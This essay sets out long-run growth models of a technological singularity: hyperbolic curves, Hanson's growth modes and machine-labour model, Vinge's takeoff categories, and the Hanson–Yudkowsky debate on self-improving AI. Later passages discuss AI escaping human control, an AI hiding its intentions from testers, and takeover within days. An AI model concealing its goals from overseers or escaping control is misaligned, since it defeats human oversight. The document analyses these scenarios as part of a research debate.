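# Long-run growth models of the singularity and the short transition that may decide human survival

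## What growth models of the singularity say, and what they leave out

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology, especially artificial intelligence, begins to advance so fast that the conditions of human life change completely. Some forecasters study economic growth to predict it. They fit a smooth curve to centuries or millennia of figures for world product, the total value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and extend the curve forward. Economists call the equations behind such curves long-run growth models. These models explain trends over decades or longer and ignore year-to-year movements such as recessions.

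Curves of this kind can yield a date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Robin Hanson (1998) took historical trends to suggest that growth would switch from slow to fast in roughly another century and a half.

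A growth model may correctly predict the decade in which the economy switches to faster growth, and the growth rate afterwards, without describing the transition itself. Its equation for output has no term for whether the people alive before the switch survive it. Critics argue that human survival depends on those few years of rapid change, which a curve fitted to millennia of data averages out.

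### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. This can be written as dx/dt = kx, where dx/dt is the speed at which x increases and k is the growth rate. Its doubling time is always the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by k. In Denmark, output per head grew by 1.87 per cent a year between 1870 and 2006, and so doubled about every 37 years (Groth 2015, *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*). Growth in the richest economies as a group has stayed at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, which defines "explosive growth" as world growth above 30 per cent a year.

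Growth has not been steady over longer periods. The growth rate rose with the Industrial Revolution, and in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly.

Modellers reproduce that acceleration by letting the growth rate depend on the level already reached. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the common form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which in the notation used above is dx/dt = kx^r. Growth is exponential if r equals 1 and hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with x, and x goes to infinity at a finite date. One reason to expect r to be above 1 is the economist Michael Kremer's model of population and technology, which Sandberg describes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In the model, more people produce more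 inventions, and better technology feeds more people. As long as income stays at subsistence, the yearly increase in population is proportional to the square of the population.

One example is the equation dx/dt = 0.03x^1.5, starting from x = 1. At first x grows by 3 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of x, reaching 6 per cent when x = 4. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.015t)², with t in years, so x becomes infinite after 66.7 years, when the denominator reaches zero. The table compares this curve with exponential growth at 3 per cent a year.

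| Level of x | Year the hyperbolic curve reaches it | Growth rate at that point | Year steady 3 per cent growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 4.2% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 6% | 46.2 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 8.5% | 69.3 |
| 16 | 50.0 | 12% | 92.4 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 30% | 153.5 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 | 300% | 307.0 |

The first doubling takes about 19.5 years, the next 13.8 and the one after that 9.8. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 67 years. At year 60, x has grown a hundredfold and its growth rate has only just reached the 30 per cent that counts as explosive. The rest of the growth, to ten-thousandfold and beyond, takes under seven years.

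The date of the singularity depends heavily on the exponent. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.25 lengthens the first doubling by less than two years, to 21.2 years, but moves the infinity from year 67 to year 133. Somebody living through that first doubling would struggle to tell which curve they were on. Li and colleagues, who study equations of this type for AI that speeds up AI research, point out that a fixed growth law does not show how uncertain its date is, or how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. The date also depends on what "doubling time" means. For software with a doubling time of 4.5 months, their equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months if the figure describes the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if it describes the actual length of the first doubling.

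Hardly anyone expects output to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, observe that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. A real economy could resemble such a curve only until land, energy or some other limit took hold. Ord adds that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at any finite date. If dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x), and the curve has a singularity only if that integral is finite. The integral is infinite for f(x) = x log x, so x stays finite at every date even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. A record of accelerating growth therefore does not by itself establish that the curve has a singularity.

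### Steady states and the route between them

In growth theory, an economy is in a steady state when its growth rates stay constant because all its parts have adjusted to one another. A transition path is the year-by-year route from one steady state or growth rate to another.

In the Solow model, a standard starting point for studying growth, we learn little from the steady state about how an economy gets there. As Angeletos presents the model in *Economic Growth*, a set of MIT lecture notes, households save a fixed share of output, which becomes machines and buildings, and part of the existing stock wears out each year. The economy settles where new investment just offsets wear and population growth. The ratio of output to capital is then (δ + n)/s, where δ is the rate of wear, n is population growth and s is the share saved. This ratio doesn't depend on the starting stock, so a country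 rebuilding after a war and a country coming off a boom end up in the same place if they share those three numbers and the same technology. Getting there can be slow. Angeletos reports that poor countries catch up with otherwise similar rich ones at about 2 per cent a year, which closes half of a gap in roughly 35 years.

In the model, the economy reaches its steady state from any starting stock above zero. No path leads to ruin, because the equations contain nothing that could cause it. A modeller who wants to study whether a society survives its transition therefore has to add a risk of ruin to the model.

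Research on AI and growth often deliberately leaves out the transition. In the earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek say they will study "long-run impacts rather than transition dynamics", which suits their questions about where wages and output end up. In a discussion of machinery, Groth gives a reason for focusing on the long run. A firm buying a machine can choose a design that needs many workers or few, but once the machine is in place, the number is fixed. Groth writes that this rigidity is important in the short run but may be less so in the long run, because firms can choose different designs when they invest in new machines.

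That argument holds only when change is slow compared with adjustment. When change is faster, the result is a transitional disequilibrium, a period in which wages, laws, defences or other things that normally adjust lag behind. For example, suppose contracts fix pay for a year and prices rise by 10 per cent in that time. By December a worker's pay buys 9 per cent less than it did in January. The next contract makes up the difference, and a chart of wages and prices by decade shows the two rising together. If prices double within the year, the same lag halves what the worker can buy, and a family may lose its home before the new contract starts.

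Laws can lag in the same way. Suppose a legislature needs five years to pass a law. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, the economy grows by 17 per cent in the first five years, but a law begun in year 60 would take effect in an economy sixteen times the size of the one its drafters studied.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The infinity in year 67 is a mathematical singularity. People who forecast a technological singularity usually mean something else, and their definitions vary.

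The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030 and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

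In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools. Believers in accelerating change, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hold that advances in technology speed up further advances. The bold version of this view claims that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's school holds that people cannot predict what a superhuman mind will do because they cannot think at its level, just as they cannot predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does. The intelligence-explosion school, which follows Good, expects each improvement in intelligence to trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

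In their bold forms, these views contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge's school considers unpredictable and assuming that such an AI would not change the pace of progress. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found the same three main groups. One of the nine was literally infinite progress, which few if any writers find plausible.

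Long-run growth curves measure accelerating change, but the fears for human survival concern machines more intelligent than people. A curve could fit centuries of data on world product well and still contain no information about such machines.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the interval in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, perhaps so gradual that people would dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff, whose onset he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake, might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one.

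Thirteen years later, in the interview *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (Think:Act Magazine, 2018), Vinge called the speed of the transition perhaps the most dangerous issue of all. By then he was saying that a hard takeoff could take a few months or a few hours, and a soft one years or decades. He objected to both four days and a few months because they leave no room for human planning. Takeoffs are therefore better classified by whether society has time to respond (soft) or not (hard) than by how long they last. By that standard, a six-month takeoff would be hard for a legislature that needs five years to pass a law, and possibly soft for a software company that can repair its systems in a week.

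Trammell and Korinek point out that if research and development is automated first, growth theory predicts a nearly discontinuous change with minimal warning in the usual economic indicators, so steady figures cannot rule it out.

Writers on the singularity take four positions on what growth curves can contribute to understanding the transition. Hanson divides history into long growth modes with jumps between them, and holds that the record of past growth applies to the transition too. Yudkowsky disagrees, because an AI improving its own design could go from below human ability to far above it before the rest of the world can react. Sandberg and Ord both hold that a curve that runs to infinity shows only that its equation must fail before that point and something unmodelled must take over. The builders of recent takeoff models have concluded that the transition needs its own model, which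 tracks AI capabilities month by month instead of inferring them from the growth of the world economy.

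## The view that past growth describes the transition too

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks growth data can describe the switch to faster growth as well as the long periods before and after it. Growth in world output has sped up enormously at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. Hanson uses those two changes to estimate how fast the economy would grow after the next one and how long the change would take.

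### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998; figures below are from the May 2000 revision) fits a formula to two million years of world product. Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so the economic historian Bradford DeLong estimated it from population, reasoning that income per person stayed close to subsistence until recent centuries. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest entries with newer population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

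Within each of Hanson's growth modes, the economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. Writing, printing and electricity sustained growth without raising its rate, so they each belong within a mode. Only a few changes have raised the rate. Hanson tentatively suggests that a faster mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. On this account, farming became possible only once there were enough hunters, and industry only once there were enough farmers.

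At first Hanson simply added exponential curves together. Four of them fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, while the best hyperbolic curve had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no period Hanson could name. It seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a CES function, a formula with constant elasticity of substitution, which has a parameter for how gradual each passage is:

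C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and C is world product. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). Since y grows faster than x, this weight rises from near zero to near one along an S-shaped curve, and the parameter a sets how steep the rise is. If a equals 1, C is the sum of x and y. If a is very large, the economy jumps to the faster rate as soon as y overtakes x, and if a is close to zero, the transition takes many doublings. Hanson reads values above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old, and values below 1 as a sign that the two complement each other.

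Three exponentials joined in this way fitted slightly better than the sum of four, with an average error of 1.7 per cent and the same number of free parameters. The table gives the results and includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings so far | Value of a on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
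| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

These figures imply that the weight on farming rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, or less than three doubling times of the farming economy. The same rise for industry took about 430 years, or 68 doubling times of the industrial economy. The transition to industry was shorter in years but far more gradual relative to the new economy's growth rate. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farms.

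The date of 2020 for industry looks odd because it marks the midpoint of the transition from farming to industry. On this fit the world is still in that transition, and the doubling time is still falling from the 15 years or so that Hanson observed around 2000 toward 6.3 years.

The formula traces the path of total output well, but its two terms do not correspond to anything anyone could have measured at the time. The terms are equal in 2020 and the industrial one doubles every 6.3 years, so in 1750 it must have been less than a trillionth of the farming term. Britain's mills and mines were already a much larger share of the world economy than that, so the industrial term cannot represent a small industrial sector growing inside a farming economy.

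### The next transition, year by year

If the next mode were faster than industry by the same factor as one of the earlier speed-ups, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date when that mode would begin is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1996 or 1976. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting only how much each mode's own term grew while that mode dominated gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

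Hanson described the transition in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which the cryptographer Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a futurists' mailing list. The essay assumes the transition will be as gradual as the one to industry. The right-hand column below applies the CES formula with *a* = 0.094 and a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and sets growth in 2042 at Hanson's 8 per cent. The results are close to Hanson's figures and extend two years beyond them.

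| Year | Growth rate in Hanson's essay | Growth rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% | 6.1% |
| 2041 | about 6.5%, within normal fluctuation | 6.5% |
| 2042 | 8% | 8% |
| 2043 | 14% | 15% |
| 2044 | 50% | 43% |
| 2045 | 150% | 156% |
| 2046 | 500% | 501% |
| 2047 | – | about 1,050% |
| 2048 | – | about 1,410% |

The formula's rates compound continuously, so a rate of 150 per cent held for a year would multiply output by about 4.5. Output rises by about half in the first three years after 2041, then more than a hundred-thousandfold in the next three. Someone watching the yearly statistics would see good growth in 2042 and remarkable growth in 2043, with little time left after that.

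Hanson's model includes a transition path, unlike growth models that compare only the long periods before and after a change. In the essay, wages fall during the transition along with the price of the machines that replace workers, and people who own nothing but their labour "could die of starvation". Hanson warned that anyone who waits to see the transition before believing in it might not have time to arrange another income. He based this danger on reasoning about wages, which the growth formula doesn't include because its only variable is output.

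The five-year climb also depends on which past transition the next one resembles. The weight on the new mode goes from 10 to 90 per cent in about three years with industry's value of *a*, but in about six weeks with farming's. Hanson acknowledged in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, that a transition like the agricultural one would be even more sudden. The record contains one example of each kind, so it gives little reason to prefer three years to six weeks.

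### A test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and seeing what they forecast for the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise, and the CES model, which Hanson prefers, forecast a 22-fold one.

Most of the CES model's error was in its timing. Using only data up to 1900, it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years it gave with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model's dates are less reliable than its growth rates.

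This was a fairly easy test, because industry was already well under way in 1900. Predicting a mode that has not started is harder, but the table allows a rough attempt. Somebody in the farming era who knew the two earlier speed-ups, of 150 and 250 times, could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by those numbers and predicted a next doubling time of 3.6 to 6 years, close to the fitted 6.3. If they had also expected farming to last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, they would have put industry's midpoint about 1,200 years too late. However, 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry approaches in the fitted model, and the world economy has never yet doubled that fast.

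In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson said his model implies smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited archaeologists who had found that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than previously thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan held objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they are only indirect evidence about output. The post also treats the arrival of farming as about as smooth as that of industry, whereas the fitted values of *a* in the table make it much sharper.

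### When machines replace workers

A fit to past growth cannot show what would cause the next speed-up. In a 2004 essay, Hanson looked for the cause in labour, because about 70 per cent of world income pays for it. Land and energy account for such a small share of income that even a dramatic improvement in either would have little effect on total output.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what would happen if machines could do human jobs. The simplest model in the paper gives output as

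Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much output depends on each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and any machines intelligent enough to take their place.

Nobody builds such machines while they cost too much, so computers only assist people, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough for a machine worker to pay for itself, investors build machine workers until an additional one earns no more than an ordinary computer. Competition pulls human wages to the same level, and from then on wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that these prices halve every two years, so wages would fall to about a thirtieth of their earlier level within ten years.

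Growth speeds up at the same moment. In a steady state its rate is

g = (growth of A + α × growth of human population + γ × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose cautious values of α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing by 1 per cent a year and population by 1.5 per cent. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall by about 34.7 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Before machines replace workers, the numerator is 1 + 0.375 + 0.69, or about 2.07, and the denominator is 0.48, which gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year. Once machines do the work, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, raising it from 0.02 to 0.27. The numerator becomes 1 + 0.27 × 34.7, or about 10.4, the denominator falls to 0.23, and growth rises to 45 per cent a year. The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months.

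In this simple version, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also built a version in which they take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage over them. Suppose that, with jobs ranked by this advantage, it is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years, provided output per person grew by 22 per cent a year. The share of output paid to human workers would fall by two-thirds while output per person roughly doubled, so the average wage would end about a quarter lower.

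Some changes to the assumptions make the result less extreme. If customers insist on humans for certain services, and those services keep a fixed weight of 0.05 in production, the doubling time is 27 months and wages keep rising with output. People who own a constant share of all capital also grow rich whatever happens to wages. Other changes make growth faster. When Hanson let technology improve with accumulated experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate, and growth accelerated without end.

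### Finney's question

When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he asked how it fitted with Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* Hanson had argued there that the world economy needs a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. Yet in 2004 he expected a computer technology to do just that. His favoured candidate was the upload, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain.

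The 1998 argument starts from saving and investment. People save only if the return makes up for waiting, and they want a higher return when they expect to be richer later anyway. Hanson put the required return at p + g, where p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3 per cent a year) and g is the growth of consumption per person. Let σ be the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, divided by the fraction of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. With population growth of n, total growth g + n must equal σ(p + g), which rearranges to

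g = (σp − n) / (1 − σ)

Hanson estimated that σ rose from 0.13 in 1750 to 0.68 in 1995. With his 1995 estimate of 1.4 per cent for n, this gives the familiar g of 2 per cent. Growth would be 13 per cent if σ rose to 0.9, and 29 per cent at 0.95. If σ kept rising at its past pace, it would be close to 1 around 2150, which is why Hanson forecast fast growth in about a century and a half.

A single technology could bring that date forward only if it improved nearly every kind of capital. Investors race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, and the race uses up most of any extra profit. An invention that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may therefore leave growth unchanged. To speed up growth, it has to raise the return on the worst project that anybody still funds. The inputs it fails to improve become bottlenecks. If generating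 electricity cost almost nothing, for instance, consumers would at first save little, because most of what they pay is for transmission.

Machines that can do almost any human job come much closer to meeting these conditions than the computers of 1998 did, since nearly every project needs labour. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson added three reasons why growth would then speed up. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than a family can raise and educate a person. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. A bigger computer industry attracts more research, which lowers the cost further.

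This answers half of Finney's question by explaining why machine labour could do what earlier inventions could not. It does not explain why the economy would absorb machine labour within five years. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that new machines are available the moment investors pay for them, so absorption takes no time. The five-year path is the 430-year transition to industry, shortened roughly in proportion to the new doubling time. This is realistic only if the time needed to build power stations, rewrite laws and reorganise firms shrinks by the same factor. The bottlenecks described in the 1998 essay are a reason to expect that some of these tasks would not speed up that much.

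Economists still make the slow-absorption argument. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain of tasks limited by its weakest links. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, so the large gains come late. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. Neither work rules out Hanson's fast mode later in the century. Jones adds that harm could come sooner than the gains, because an attacker can stop the whole chain by breaking one link.

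### How much two or three transitions can support

The most common objection to the forecast is that it extrapolates from very few cases. The table contains three speed-ups, and the earliest, from brain growth to hunting, compares the size of animals' brains with the size of an economy. Only two passages have a fitted value of a. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to think growth modes follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, though it accepts Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson also became more cautious. He wrote in May 2000 that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the abstract of a later version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

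Hanson's forecasts also changed considerably as he revised the model. In a message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the next growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites a median forecast, from the same historical work, that a doubling time of one to two years would start around 2025. That date has passed without any such change. By May 2000 he preferred a doubling time of about two weeks. The choice of formula matters as much as the history, since the sum of four exponentials, fitted to the same 54 points, gives doubling times anywhere from 18 days to four years.

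Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about which growth rate to assume for the industrial economy. The IEEE Spectrum article starts from the current doubling time of 15 years, predicts a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a doubling time of a week to a month. But 15 years divided by those factors is three weeks to three months. The shorter range requires the six-year doubling time that the CES model projects for industry. If industry were still speeding up towards that rate, growth should have risen from about 3.7 per cent in 1950 to about 5.1 per cent in 2003. Yet the same article reports that growth was relatively steady over that period. The 6 per cent at which the 2004 illustration begins depends on the same unfinished speed-up.

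The data are weak as well. DeLong (1998) multiplied the rise in output per person since 1800 by four, to allow for the many goods that did not exist then, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. He also published a series without the adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted one, which DeLong preferred. The factor of four accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings listed for industry in the table. Evidence for the distant past is scarce. David Roodman began his study of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially conjectural. That start date excludes almost all of the hunting mode.

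One commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* complained that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never systematically measured how well his model fit the data. Hanson did report average errors, but he had no explicit statistical model of the noise in the data. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an error of 1.7 per cent is meaningfully better than one of 1.8, or how wide the margin of error around a value such as 0.094 should be. These weaknesses make the length and date of a transition much more uncertain than the forecasts given in weeks suggest, though they do not make a fast transition unlikely.

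### A decade in which to notice faults

In 2023 Hanson applied the model to the risk that AI might escape human control, in a blog post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause. He considered a decade plenty of time for the people who routinely test large computer systems to notice that an AI's behaviour does not match its owners' goals.

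A decade is longer than the five years in the 2004 illustration, though the formula takes about seven years to go from the first noticeable change to a 90 per cent weight on the new mode. Hanson also said that another transition, to an even faster mode, might follow within a year or two.

In a 2019 interview, which the research group AI Impacts summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also said AI progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much notice. The 2023 post adds that in past transitions large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. Hanson expects many competing AI ventures, each a small part of the economy, and thinks competition would keep them tolerable, as it does with large organisations today. He debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008.

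One reader who disputed the post's history pointed out, in a discussion titled *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, that each transition began in a small place. A few thousand early humans in East Africa, perhaps a hundred thousand to a million farmers in Mesopotamia, and a few million people in industrial Britain all started changes that took over the world, and the other hominids are gone. Local origins are compatible with Hanson's slow transitions, since farming took millennia to spread, but they undermine the idea that transitions are safe because everyone takes part. Another commenter objected that estimating the length of a fourth transition from three earlier cases leaves very wide error bars.

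*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a more basic doubt about when it is legitimate to extrapolate a trend at all. It asks whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would kill all of humanity. People would answer by working out what the bomb does, not by noting that economic transitions have always taken longer than an explosion. The post argues that we should likewise find out whether an AI could take over in a week by studying how such an AI would work. An unsigned reply below the post objects that critics who reject historical rates appeal only to uncertainty and offer no other basis for estimating a rate.

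Hanson's post describes how testing could fail if an AI grew too fast for its testers, or if it formed its own intentions and hid them beforehand. He called this logically possible, but thought it so far from all previous experience that he was disappointed so many people considered it likely.

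## The view that a fast local process escapes the growth curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that past growth is a poor guide to AI because people with brains of essentially the same design produced all of it. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving its own ability to make improvements. Since the 1990s he has defended, often against Hanson, several versions of the hypothesis that such an AI could leave people far behind before they could react.

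### The doubling argument

The oldest version of this view comes from *Staring Into The Singularity*, a web page Yudkowsky (1996) announced in November 1996. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years, while the people designing them thought no faster than before. Suppose computers reach human ability and take over the design work. Their first doubling still takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky expected human-equivalent computers around 2035. He called the projection fairly pessimistic because it assumes that the machines get faster but don't think any better.

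The same idea can be written as an equation for continuous growth. Let s be the machines' speed as a multiple of human speed. The machines experience s years of thinking time per calendar year, and s grows at a rate k of about 0.35 per year of thinking time, enough to double in two such years. So ds/dt = ks², which is hyperbolic growth with r equal to 2, and s reaches infinity after 1/k, or 2.9, calendar years. The four-year answer is longer because it assumes the machines move to faster hardware only at the end of each doubling.

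Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, objected that if hardware progress sped up in proportion to the thinking devoted to it, doubling times should have shortened as the number of hardware researchers grew. He wrote that they had not shortened to match over the previous half century, but he gave no figures and asked whether anyone had some. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would double the rate of progress.

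This is good evidence about adding researchers, but the doubling argument is about speeding them up. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave reasons to expect more from extra speed than from extra researchers. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow ones often can't do the work of a fast one, because some steps can't start until others finish.

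Fast researchers would still have to wait for factories. Suppose each new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, however quickly the machines design it. Successive doublings of speed then take 27, 15, 9 and 6 months, and so on, approaching three. Growth in speed approaches sixteenfold a year, but speed never becomes infinite. More generally, Ord states that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the length of one cycle of self-improvement, rapidly approaches zero.

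In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reposted in Yudkowsky (2001), Yudkowsky described the infinity as half-serious speculation. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future, and doubted that their progress would slow down or speed up in proportion. While people do the designing, faster computers speed up only part of the job. In 2013 he still maintained that computers would improve much faster once their designers ran on them. Hanson's evidence about the number of researchers does not refute that claim.

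### The Extropians exchange of 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, from 6 to 20 September.

One of the commenters, Max More, was sure that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason for it to immediately become drastically more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered with a model of a seed AI, an AI built to understand and improve its own design. The model has three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware, and intelligence is what lets the program improve its efficiency.

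The outcome depends on how much further gain each gain makes possible. If each gain is half as large as the one before, a first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each is nine-tenths as large, the total approaches 100. If each is at least as large as the one before, the process continues until conditions change. Yudkowsky called the level at which this begins the "Transcend Point", and a level at which returns fall to almost nothing a "bottleneck".

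He guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be the AI's understanding of its own architecture. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb, had stalled because it could not program itself with abilities in new domains. He thought an AI that got past this bottleneck would soon pass human level, because it would combine human judgement with a computer's speed, like a Garry Kasparov who could wonder where to put his queen and check a million moves in a fraction of a second. It might also have hardware to spare. If its first design needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to think as well as a person, then an AI that became as efficient as the brain could do the same thinking on 1 per cent of its hardware.

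Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. People all have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that every mind hits a bottleneck at that level. He thought an AI could stall at human level for up to ten years, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

Yudkowsky wrote on the mailing list that a seed AI would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In the thread *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he reasoned that each gain either sustains the chain of self-improvement or doesn't, so progress would be slow only when people helped or added hardware. This omits the intermediate case in which each gain leads to one that is barely larger, so the AI improves without bottlenecks or snaps.

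Hanson drew three lessons from other cases in which intelligence had grown. He argued that searchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder even for a cleverer searcher. He also argued that the whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving by itself, and that large, easy gains are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that in all of these cases one thing was improving another. Evolution had shaped human brains, which had not redesigned evolution or themselves.

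Hanson answered on 10 September that cultures do change themselves, by choosing what to teach the young. He also argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen great insights, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. No such page existed, so he concluded that the many small insights that take years to learn must matter a great deal. Lenat himself had concluded that AI now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge, and had started the Cyc project to collect them.

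Yudkowsky wrote such a page the same day, with one sentence for each of five AI systems. He pointed out that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He thought that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals. The comparison with relativity supports Hanson as much as Yudkowsky, because those years of study are the delay Hanson had in mind. An AI might study faster than a physicist, but that would have to be argued separately.

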